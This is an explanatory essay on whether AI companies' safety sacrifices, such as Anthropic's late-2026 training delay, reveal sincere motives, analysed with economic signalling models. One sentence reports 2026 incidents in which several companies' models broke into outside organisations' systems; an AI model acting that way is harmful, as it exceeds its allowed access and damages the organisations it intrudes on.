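# How AI companies' safety sacrifices can pay for themselves, and what they still reveal about motive

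## What a safety sacrifice is and why people read motives from it

AI companies sometimes give up money, speed or control and say they did it for safety. A company may hold back a finished model, turn down a contract, or ask a legislature to regulate it. Observers tend to treat such acts as evidence of what the company's leaders care about, because people who give something up for a goal probably care about that goal. This inference is less reliable when the company benefits from the act.

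In a recent example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks on 30 November 2026. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident lay behind the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Anthropic also moved more than 100 further employees to safety and security projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the postponement.

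The rise does not prove that the delay helped Anthropic financially. An automated market alert, MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, listed the delay as bad news for the stock, alongside two pieces of good news: an analyst's estimate of higher revenue, and the company's entry into stock indexes that many funds must copy. The longer record is also inconclusive. Anthropic has presented itself as the careful developer since its founding, and its revenue grew from nothing in early 2023, when Claude first went on sale, to $17 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to figures in finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026). That growth is equally consistent with the company succeeding despite the cost of its caution and with caution being good business.

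### Costs, returns and what is left over

A *safety sacrifice* is an act by which a company visibly gives up money, speed, customers or control and cites safety as the reason, whether or not that is the true reason. The *gross cost* is what the company gives up through the act, before counting any return. A *private benefit* is anything of value the act brings to the company or its leaders, as distinct from the safety it brings to the public. The act was a *net sacrifice* if its gross cost exceeded the private benefits the company expected when it decided. It was a *disguised investment* if the company presented it as a sacrifice but expected, when it decided, private benefits that matched or exceeded the gross cost.

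Northgate, an invented company, turns down a contract that would have brought in $300 million and cost $200 million to serve. The gross cost of refusing is the $100 million in lost profit, although headlines would probably say $300 million. Northgate's managers expect the refusal to bring in $40 million of extra profit from business customers who want a cautious supplier, and to save $20 million in recruiting. They also expect a one-in-ten chance that the goodwill will win a government contract worth $100 million in profit, which adds $10 million. The expected private benefits total $70 million, so the refusal is a net sacrifice of $30 million. If the managers instead expected $90 million from business customers, the benefits would total $120 million, and the same refusal, announced in the same way, would be a disguised investment with an expected gain of $20 million.

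Both terms depend on what the company expected when it made the decision. If Northgate expected $70 million back and later received $500 million, it still made a net sacrifice and was lucky. If it expected $120 million and received nothing, it made a bad investment. Outsiders can usually see the outcome but rarely the forecast, which is one reason a company's later growth is weak evidence of whether it made a net sacrifice.

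The gross cost also depends on what else the company could have done. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but says that at other times it has no choice. A company that lacks the computing capacity to serve a customer gives up nothing by refusing that customer on principle.

"Disguised" describes only how a company presents an act, whatever its motive. People who care about safety will gladly take a precaution that also makes money. The November delay may include an example. Mathur reports that Anthropic is building restricted computing clusters to keep hackers from stealing its models and the technology behind them. A theft could give a dangerous model to people who would misuse it, and it would also give away the company's most valuable property. Economists use signalling models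 to work out how much an act that serves both safety and profit can still reveal about the people who chose it.

### The companies, and the case for building what one fears

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees say the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Some add that personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played a part. Anthropic, which now has more than 5,000 employees, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose.

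OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's closest rival, began in 2015 as a non-profit. It has also made safety sacrifices. In September 2026 it halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, makes the Muse models. Both parent companies earn most of their money from advertising, so withholding an AI product would affect a smaller share of their income than it would at Anthropic or OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, makes the Grok models and now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. It competes with Anthropic but also sells it computing capacity. In its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to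 the public, Anthropic disclosed agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion on this capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

Four of the five companies (all but xAI) appear in KTVU's list of 2026 incidents in which a company's models broke into outside organisations' systems. Google disclosed its case only after the *Wall Street Journal* inquired.

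Several of these companies' leaders say their product could be catastrophic and continue to build it. Anthropic has given the fullest defence of doing so. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds a premise on which the rest of the argument depends, that the size of the risk varies with the choices of whoever builds the technology. If that is right, a careful builder can lower the total risk by taking part.

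Amodei calls the way this should work the "race to the top". He means that AI companies should compete on safety, not that they should race to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He describes several channels for this. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt. Its responsible practices attract talented people, and rivals who lose those people copy the practices. Its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. When candidates accept an offer because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice soon afterward.

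Amodei concedes a tension in the plan, since a leading company has more power to move the others towards better safety practice but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz presses this point, arguing that Anthropic is running two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practice, and that this is a bad trade-off if even its best practice falls far short of what the danger requires. He also notes Amodei's admission that the strategy still works, though less strongly, for a company that is not in the lead.

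The race to the top works by making safety good for business. The better it works, the more staff and customers a careful company gains, and the more its rivals will imitate it for commercial reasons alone. A successful race would therefore lead to many safety measures across the industry that reveal little about what anyone values. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. That is the company's own account, which readers can test only by examining the cost and expected return of each act.

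### Who reads motives, and what they decide

AI company leaders who care about safety can publish the same mission statement as leaders who care only about profit. People who deal with these companies therefore look for actions that require a sacrifice, and they base decisions on what they find.

Someone choosing an employer is committing several years of work and often a large part of their savings, held as company stock. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits came because of a practice they admired. Staff can also draw unfavorable conclusions from the evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives".

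Legislators must decide how far to rely on companies' voluntary promises and how much weight to give a company's advice on the law that will govern it. Amodei has defended two laws on frontier AI (the most capable models), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as considerate of small companies because their provisions depend on annual revenue of $500 million or more. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, notes that startups dispute whether such thresholds spare them. Legislators' trust in Amodei's motives will determine whether they treat his view as expert advice or as a large company's attempt to shape the rules for its competitors.

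Business customers cannot inspect the inner workings of the service they buy, and they must judge whether the supplier will keep its promises once doing so becomes expensive. Rival companies face the most delicate judgement. If a rival believes that Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model, it can slow down too without falling behind, or it can try to overtake. If it thinks the restraint is for show, it has no reason to change its plans.

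### The acts and the returns

The acts that people cite as proof of sincerity fall into a handful of kinds.

- Withheld models: a company delays a model, limits access to it, or does not release it. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety.
- Refused contracts: a company turns down work, or terms attached to work, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.
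- Refused customers: a company declines to sell to a whole class of buyers whom it considers dangerous.
- Support for regulation: a company backs rules that will bind it too.
- Restrictive corporate structures: founders or owners give up some of their power over the company, for example to a trust.

A safety sacrifice has five possible returns to set against its costs. *Customers* may prefer a supplier with a record of caution. *Staff* may join more readily, stay longer or accept less pay. The company may gain *government standing*, meaning access to officials and influence over policy, though a refusal can also damage that standing. A *brand* built on safety can distinguish a company whose products resemble its competitors'. A rule or norm that the company asked for may place heavier *burdens on rivals* than on the company itself. A single act can bring several of these returns, and it is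 easy to count the same gain twice, for instance when a customer signs because of the brand.

### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, making it the first stand-alone developer of frontier models to list. It raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, plus $26 billion from a private placement with selected investors, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). No company had raised more in a public offering. The previous record holder, SpaceX, had raised $75 billion in June, which later grew to $86 billion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

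Reports of Anthropic's value differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly because they count shares in two ways. Some count only existing shares, called shares outstanding, while others use the fully diluted count, which adds the shares that employees' stock options and similar claims would create. The National gives both values for the first day's close. In the table, "scaled" marks a value calculated from that close in proportion to the share price; the other values come from press reports.

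| Date and share price | Value on shares outstanding | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, $83 | $1.1 trillion (scaled) | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade on 19 November, $111.50 | $1.5 trillion (scaled) | $2 trillion |
| Close on 19 November, $97.17 | $1.27 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| Low on 25 November, $73.85 | $1.0 trillion (scaled) | $1.3 trillion (scaled) |
| High on 3 December, $122.18 | $1.63 trillion | $2.2 trillion (scaled) |

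The prices and the value for 3 December, the latest figures, come from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Mixing the two counts produces false changes in value. Nolan put the company at about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion nine days later. That looks like a loss of more than 40 per cent, but the share price was never more than 24 per cent below the first day's close.

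The listing makes the question of motive more pressing because much more money now depends on the answer. The seven founders together own about 10 per cent of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). They have said they will give 80 per cent of their equity to philanthropy, but the Los Angeles Times notes that nothing obliges them to. Outside shareholders can now press for profit, and Anthropic warns them in its prospectus that failing to manage AI safety risks could harm its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

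In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from the same prospectus that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic on its own delayed its next model by six weeks. That counts against his second conclusion, although a delay that short is a fairly mild test of it.

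### Sincerity and safety are different questions

Arguments about these companies often confuse whether an act was sincere with whether it made anyone safer. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Someone can hold that view and still believe that Anthropic's leaders are sincere, since sincere people can misjudge a danger or speed up the race they hoped to restrain. An insincere act can also protect people. If a company withholds a dangerous model purely for publicity, the public is as safe as if the motive had been noble.

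The only question here is whether a company's concern for safety is sincere. Sincerity matters in practice because it affects what the company will do in the future. A company that has been careful because caution benefited it can be expected to stay careful for as long as the benefits last. People who join its staff, buy its service or write laws based on its promises need to know what it will do when the benefits stop.

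## How a repaid cost changes what an act reveals

An expensive act reveals something about a company's motives only if a company with other motives would have been less likely to do it. The economist Michael Spence gave this idea its standard form in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), a study of employers who cannot tell how productive an applicant is until well after hiring them.

In his example, workers in one group each produce 1 unit for the employer, and workers in the other produce 2. Education doesn't raise anyone's output, but y units of it cost a less productive worker y in effort and money, and a more productive worker y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got 1.5 units would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he skips the education and takes the wage of 1. A more productive worker would be left with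 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she gets the education. Employers can then tell the two groups apart, as they could with any threshold between 1 and 2.

If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it, however high the cost. Spence also describes a stable situation in which everyone studies because employers take a missing degree as a bad sign. Employers then can't use the degree to tell the two groups apart, even though everyone bears the cost of getting it.

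Spence's model already allows for costly acts that also benefit the person who takes them. In a footnote, he counts any other return on education, such as enjoyment or status, along with the wage that the worker weighs against the cost. He also warns that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal.

### Four ways to pay

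A government that threatens war has a problem similar to a job applicant's, because it has reason to exaggerate its resolve. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways leaders can make themselves credible. They can sink costs, by spending money up front, for example on mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands, by speaking so publicly that their own citizens will punish them if they back down. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either method, though he admits that the logic behind this result does not seem to apply in every real crisis.

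Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two methods differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether its size depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of cost. Andrew Imbrie and his co-authors at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds to AI in their 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*.

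| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models |
| Sunk cost | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment cost | Later | None | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible cost | At once | The sender can offset some or all of the cost | Investments in models whose workings people can interpret |

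Most real acts mix these. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) points out that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens next and raises the chance of winning a war, so it both sinks costs and ties hands. In his model, unlike Fearon's, bluffing is possible. Company acts can be just as hard to classify. Imbrie and his co-authors count Anthropic's delay of the first Claude as an installment cost, which is right only if Anthropic did not recover the lost revenue some other way.

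The four kinds matter here because some costs only give observers evidence about the company, while others also change its later incentives. Money spent on a testing laboratory is gone whether or not the company releases a dangerous model, so the spending is only evidence of what its leaders cared about at the time. But if breaking a promise would cost $500 million, even a company that cares only about money will keep it as long as breaking it would bring in less than that. A customer can then rely on the promise without knowing the company's motives.

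Reducible costs can work either way, depending on what triggers the repayment. In Quek's version, the sender recovers the cost only by following through. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters gets its money's worth if it later fights. The same would be true of a company whose customers paid a premium for every year in which it passed an outside safety inspection. But if a widely reported refusal brings in many new customers the following week, the company recovers its money whether or not it stays careful. This repayment makes the act cheaper without giving the company a new reason to keep its word.

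Quek tested how people respond to the four kinds in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over a piece of territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. For sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at no cost, 2.99 at low cost and 4.27 at high cost, and the small fall at low cost could easily be due to chance. Low tied-hands and installment costs did not raise the rating either. Only reducible costs raised it at the low level, from 3.11 to 4.04, and at the high level it reached 4.95. Participants evidently did not find a threat less credible because the sender could recover the cost. But they were told that the sender would recover it only by carrying out the threat, and observers of a company rarely have that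 information.

### A model with two types of company

A simple model that ignores timing shows how the size of the return matters. A *sincere company* values safety for its own sake, while a *commercial company* values only its private benefits. Either can perform an act with a gross cost of c and an expected private benefit of b. The sincere company would also give up as much as v for the safety the act brings. The commercial company therefore acts if b ≥ c, and the sincere company acts if b + v ≥ c. If the two sides are exactly equal, the company does equally well whether or not it acts.

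For example, the invented company Northgate refused a contract that would have earned it $100 million in profit. In millions of dollars, c is 100. Let v be 50.

| Expected return b | Commercial company's gain from acting | Sincere company's gain from acting | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −80 | −30 | Neither |
| 60 | −40 | +10 | Only the sincere company |
| 120 | +20 | +70 | Both |

When the return is 20, refusing the contract costs too much even for the sincere company. When it is 60, only the sincere company finds refusing worthwhile, so anyone who sees the refusal and knows these numbers can be certain the company is sincere. When it is 120, both companies refuse, so observers learn nothing about which type they are seeing. The sincere company would have refused for a much smaller return, but outsiders can't see that.

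In this model, partly repaying a safety sacrifice can make it a signal of sincerity. Raising the return from 20 to 60, for example, turns an act that no company performs into one that only a sincere company performs. People who count any profit from the sacrifice as evidence against the company's sincerity, as many do, are therefore mistaken up to a point. The signal works for any return from 50 up to, but not including, 100, where the act is still a net sacrifice but a sincere company can justify it to itself.

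The act costs both types of company 100, but the sincere company values the extra safety at 50, so its net cost is in effect half its commercial rival's. That is the same ratio as in Spence's education example, where the cost itself differs between types.

A sincere company may still have no act available that would show its sincerity. Spence shows that if workers could buy education only in blocks of one unit or three, the smaller block would be too cheap to separate more productive workers from less productive ones, and the larger would be too expensive for anyone. Similarly, a company's only options might be to publish a statement of principles, which any rival would also publish, or to cancel its main product, which would ruin it.

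### When observers do not know the return

Suppose observers think there is a 20 per cent chance that b was below 50, a 50 per cent chance that it was between 50 and 100, and a 30 per cent chance that it was 100 or more. A sincere company acts in the last two cases, so its chance of acting is 80 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a commercial company, which acts only in the last case.

The *likelihood ratio* is the first chance divided by the second, 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.67. An observer multiplies their earlier odds of sincerity by this number. Someone who began at 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1, moves to odds of 2.67 to 1, or 73 per cent. A sceptic who began at 10 per cent reaches only 23 per cent. The act multiplies both observers' odds by the same amount, but they still disagree because they began far apart.

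Failing to act is also evidence. A sincere company has a 20 per cent chance of not acting and a commercial one has a 70 per cent chance, so an observer who first thought the company 50 per cent likely to be sincere lowers that to 22 per cent.

Learning more about the returns can change these figures a great deal. If research showed that acts of this kind nearly always pay for themselves, observers might put the three chances at 5, 15 and 80 per cent. The sincere company would then have a 95 per cent chance of acting, and the commercial one an 80 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio would be 1.19, so the same act would raise an observer's confidence that the company is sincere only from 50 to 54 per cent.

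Repeating a similar act adds less evidence than an independent act would. Two independent acts with a ratio of 2.67 each would together take an observer from 50 to 88 per cent. But if a company refuses two similar contracts and the same customers reward it both times, the same doubt about b applies to both refusals. If a hidden profit explains the first, it probably explains the second too. Acts that would bring different kinds of return, or that the company performs under different conditions, add more evidence.

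### When the return depends on belief

So far the return has been a fixed sum. In practice, part of it often comes from reputation, because customers and recruits respond to a company they believe is sincere. Let b = 20 + 100 × μ, where μ is the probability observers assign to a company being sincere after they see it act. The cost is still 100, v is still 50, and half of all companies are sincere.

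If observers fully believe every company that acts, μ is 1 and the return is 120, so a commercial company gains 20 by imitating the sincere ones. But if every commercial company does so, the act no longer distinguishes sincere companies from commercial ones. μ then falls back to 0.5, the return drops to 70, and each imitator loses 30.

The balance lies where a commercial company does equally well whether it imitates or not:

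20 + 100μ = 100, so μ = 0.8.

At that level of belief every sincere company acts, because it gains 100 + 50 − 100 = 50. If a share p of commercial companies imitates them, sincere companies make up 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5p), or 1 / (1 + p), of those that act. Observers who judge correctly will believe that a company that acts is sincere with this probability. Setting it equal to 0.8 gives p = 0.25, so a commercial company imitates one time in four. Among 200 companies, all 100 sincere ones and 25 of the 100 commercial ones act, so 80 per cent of the 125 that act are sincere.

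The share of commercial companies that imitate a safety sacrifice depends on its cost. At a cost of 110, only one in nine imitates, and observers are 90 per cent confident that a company making the sacrifice is motivated by safety. At 120, commercial companies no longer gain anything by imitating. At 70 or below, every company makes the sacrifice.

This calculation assumes that observers take any company that does not act to be commercial, so inactive companies get no benefit from reputation. That is correct in the model, where every sincere company acts. In practice, a sincere company may have had no dangerous model to withhold and no objectionable contract to refuse. Suppose that 25 of the 100 sincere companies never get such a chance, and that no commercial company imitates the other 75. The inactive companies are then 25 sincere and 100 commercial ones, so observers give each a 20 per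 cent chance of being sincere, which is worth 20 to it. A commercial company that acted would collect 120 but lose that 20, leaving 100, exactly the cost, so it would gain nothing by imitating. Acts can therefore be more informative when observers allow that an inactive company may be sincere.

Blanket distrust can deter even sincere companies from making safety sacrifices. If observers dismiss every sacrifice as publicity, μ is 0 and the return is only 20. A sincere company then counts 20 + 50 = 70 against a cost of 100 and does not act, so observers never see an act that might correct them. Spence found the same problem in the job market, where employers never see evidence against their beliefs about a level of education that nobody chooses.

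Returns that don't depend on reputation weaken the signal most. If the fixed part of the return rises from 20 to 50 and nothing else changes, a commercial company breaks even when μ is 0.5. That is what observers believe when every company acts, so every company does. Anthropic's restricted computing clusters may bring this kind of return, since protecting valuable property benefits the owner whatever anyone thinks of its motives.

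### Rewards, image and acts that are hard to fake

*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, 2006) models people who differ in how much they care about others, money and their own image. A reward for a good deed attracts people who want the reward, so observers become less sure why anyone did it, and the deed earns less admiration. If enough people were acting partly for the admiration, offering a reward can even reduce the number who act. Publicity can cause the same doubt, because observers may attribute a very visible good deed to vanity.

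A return of 60 made the signal possible in the simple model, but there both types value the return equally. Suppose instead that the return is worth 110 to one in five commercial companies, perhaps because they are struggling to recruit, and 60 to the rest. The companies that value it at 110 will act too. The likelihood ratio then falls to 1 / 0.2 = 5, and an observer who began at 50 per cent reaches 83 per cent instead of certainty. Partial repayment still makes a signal possible, but a weaker one, and observers need to ask how much the particular company stood to gain.

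*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses "beneficence signaling" for all the ways AI developers can convey that their technology and their way of building it are good for society. These include deliberate statements, such as a list of ethical principles, and anything else outsiders can observe, including what a company chooses not to do. What a signal means depends on the conduct that accompanies it in practice, and this may differ from what the sender intended. A company's ethical principles may therefore be useless for predicting what it will do, even if the people who wrote them were sincere.

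Rosenstock separates signals that are costly from signals that are hard to fake. A Thomson's gazelle that sees a predator leaps high into the air, which is hard to fake because a slow or weak animal cannot do it well. The bright colours of poisonous frogs can be faked, and some harmless frogs have them and enjoy the same protection. A signal that others could copy can still work if it costs enough, provided that honest senders can bear the cost. She does not think the distinction is sharp, because leaping also costs the gazelle something. She concludes that cost and difficulty of faking are two ways of looking at the same effect on incentives.

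An act is hard to fake when it would cost companies that lack the quality it signals far more than those that have it. Suppose an outside audit costs a careful company 10 but would cost a careless one 200, because the careless company would have to rebuild its procedures to pass. If passing earns either company 100, only the careful one agrees to the audit, and it makes a profit of 90. Agreeing is therefore evidence that a company is careful, even though it profits from the audit. But a commercial company may be careful because carefulness pays, so to learn about motive, observers still need to see a company accept a cost that a commercial company would not.

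Rosenstock also warns that rewarding a signal gradually makes it less informative. She cites the story of colonial officials in India whose bounty on dead cobras encouraged people to breed them. Amodei's race to the top carries the same risk, because companies may adopt only the part of a rewarded practice that outsiders can see.

### Where two types are too few

The model treats motive as fixed, but a company's motives can change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and identifies two difficulties. A country's aims can shift because new people take office or the same people change their minds, and its present behaviour may be a poor guide to what it would do with much more power. The first difficulty applies to a company that replaces its board, and the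 second to a company whose next model is worth a hundred times as much as the one it withheld. An act in 2023 can therefore be good evidence of what a company's leaders wanted then but weak evidence of what the company will do now.

Patell and Guest add an objection that is harder to answer. Sunk costs reveal sincerity only if sincere actors are more willing to pay them, but an insincere actor sometimes has more to gain from trust because it plans to exploit that trust. Suppose full belief is worth 100 to a sincere company, as before, but 200 to a commercial one that intends to abandon its caution once rivals and regulators have relaxed. If both types act and observers see a 50 per cent chance that the company is sincere, the commercial company collects 20 + 100 = 120 for a cost of 100. It therefore always imitates the sincere company, and observers learn nothing from the act. It is unclear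 how often AI companies are in this position, but the risk is greatest where trust would bring a lasting benefit, such as lighter regulation.

A company's founders, directors, investors and staff may also support the same decision for different reasons, and concern for safety comes in degrees. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional. Inaction doesn't prove indifference either, because a sincere company that thinks a particular precaution is useless puts v at zero for that act and will behave exactly as a commercial company would.

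Finally, Spence built his model for people who enter the market too rarely to invest in a reputation, whereas AI companies deal with the same customers, legislators and recruits repeatedly. A commercial company may therefore accept a loss this year to earn trust that it can use for a decade, so b has to include these later returns. Employers, however, can correct their mistakes once the people they hire start work and reveal their productivity. Observers of AI companies seldom get such clear evidence, because a company's motives become visible mainly when caution stops being profitable, which may not happen for years.

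## Business customers, and safety work that improves the product

PitchBook (2026) estimated that businesses brought in about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Whether the company's caution pays for itself therefore depends more on how they react than on the consumer sign-ups that followed its dispute with the Pentagon.

A safety record can win business customers because they cannot fully inspect the product themselves. A bank that wants a model to answer its customers' questions has reason to fear that the model will leak account details or give wrong advice, leading to lawsuits and embarrassing headlines. The bank can test the model on a few thousand questions, but not on everything its customers will ask, and it cannot see how the supplier trained the model. It therefore relies on the supplier's record, such as whether the supplier has published safety research, held back models or handled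 past accidents well. If the record is reassuring, the bank may choose that supplier over a rival, accept a higher price or stay longer.

Suppose a serious incident would cost a bank $200 million, and the chance of one is 5 per cent a year with an ordinary supplier and 2 per cent with a careful one. The careful supplier saves the bank an average of $6 million a year, so the bank would pay up to $6 million a year more for it. If the bank is only 50 per cent sure that the supplier is careful, it would pay at most $3 million more. The supplier can therefore profit from anything that makes the bank more confident that it is careful, including a well-publicised safety sacrifice.

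The bank pays for carefulness whatever the motive behind it, so a commercially motivated company that takes the same precautions is worth the same $6 million to it. The bank also cares mainly about harm to itself, so a precaution that protects the public may be useless or even inconvenient to it.

### Safety research that improves the product

Some safety work can also bring in money, even if no one admires it, because it produces a better model. The standard example is training from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to make the model more likely to give answers people would rate highly. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that researchers first developed the method as a safety technique, but it also made models more helpful. The training also makes offensive replies less common, which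 matters to any business that puts its own name on a chatbot.

Delaney, Guest and Williams collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was about improving human feedback, and another 19 were about interpretability, which means working out what a model's internal numbers represent. Only one involved building models designed to misbehave in order to study how deception might arise, and none dealt with the risks of many AI systems interacting.

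The review considers three incentives for a company to do such research. Fewer accidents protect the company's reputation, which helps it attract customers and staff. Regulation may require the research, for example where a law says automated decisions must be explainable. The research may also make the product more useful. Delaney and colleagues left out company leaders' values, partly because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice of topics.

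Their list still helps in judging motives, because a company's spending on research with none of these returns is harder to explain commercially. They expected incentives to remain weak in three neglected areas: deliberately misbehaving models, interactions between many AI systems, and new designs that are safe from the start. Heavy spending there would be better evidence of sincerity than another paper on human feedback. But the paper counts are only a rough guide to spending. Companies have a commercial reason to keep quiet about safety research that also makes their models more capable, so the profitable share of their safety work may be larger than the published papers suggest.

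Dario Amodei made a broader version of the argument to *Fortune*, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He said Anthropic's commercial success follows from its goal of building safe AI, because businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. This is plausible when control means the model does what the customer asks. A bank that tells its chatbot never to recommend individual shares needs it to obey in every one of a million conversations, and research on keeping models within limits should help.

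A developer can also use its control over a model to make it refuse a customer's requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* raises this problem with the two advanced models that Anthropic launched in June 2026. Anthropic alone decides what the models' safeguards block and how sensitive those safeguards are, so a business that uses the models has to accept Anthropic's judgment of how much risk is tolerable.

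Microsoft offers businesses another kind of control. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues in an essay quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that a company should be able to switch general models without losing the expertise built into its own systems. Such a customer can leave a supplier whose restrictions it dislikes. It could also leave a careful supplier for a cheaper one, which would reduce the value of a safety reputation.

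### How much of the value the provider keeps

Even when customers value safety, the company that supplies it may not collect enough of that value to cover its costs. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider owns a language model and several competing firms build services on it. The firms could be travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelled bookings.

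The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over the fee for using the model, decides whether to do extra safety training of its own, and chooses how much to sell. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + d / N^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, d sets how much imperfect training adds to it, N is the effective amount of safety training data, and β sets how quickly more data reduces accidents. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the added cost.

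The effective amount of data is N = k + (n + 1)^ρ, where k is the number of examples the firm collects itself and n is the number the provider collects. The firm's own examples fit its business better, so they count for more. If ρ is 0.5, 9,999 examples from the provider are worth only 100 from the firm. But the provider's training, unlike a firm's own, helps every firm at once.

Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm whose costs fall can take sales from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry. But the provider may spend too little, because its fees don't fully repay it for the value its safety training creates.

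Suppose safety training would cost a provider $60 million and save its customers $100 million. If bargaining splits the savings equally, the provider's fees rise by $50 million and it loses $10 million on the training. A provider that cares only about profit will not do it, even though it and its customers would together gain $40 million. A provider that does it anyway makes a net sacrifice, although its customers wanted the training and paid towards it.

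Tsoy's main model assumes that accidents do not harm the provider's reputation or make it legally liable. An extension with liability gives similar results. But a company that markets itself as safe has a reputation to lose, so it may earn back more of its safety spending than Tsoy's provider does. The model also covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes. In a catastrophe, most of the harm could fall on people who buy from neither the provider nor its customers, so the provider would have even less chance of recovering the value of its precautions through fees.

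Tsoy finds that a legal minimum level of safety raises investment, whether the law applies to the provider or to the firms. But a strict minimum lowers their profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

### What business customers pay for

Anthropic's business sales have grown quickly, but we can't tell from the figures why customers buy. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, takes his figures from the company's amended prospectus. In the twelve months to 30 September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000, and about 250 brought in more than $10 million. Net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, meaning that for every $1 million existing customers had spent a year earlier, they were now spending about $9 million. They probably spent so much more because they now use AI much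 more, which could happen whether they trusted Anthropic or simply liked its models.

Figures on market share have the same limitation, and some come from people with a stake in the answer. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed businesses in November 2025 and put Anthropic's share of their spending on AI models at 40 per cent and its share of coding at 54 per cent, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The investment firm InterCapital cites what it calls independent survey data giving Claude 42 to 54 per cent of business coding, against about 21 per cent for OpenAI. The top of that range matches Menlo's figure, so some of this data may also come from an investor.

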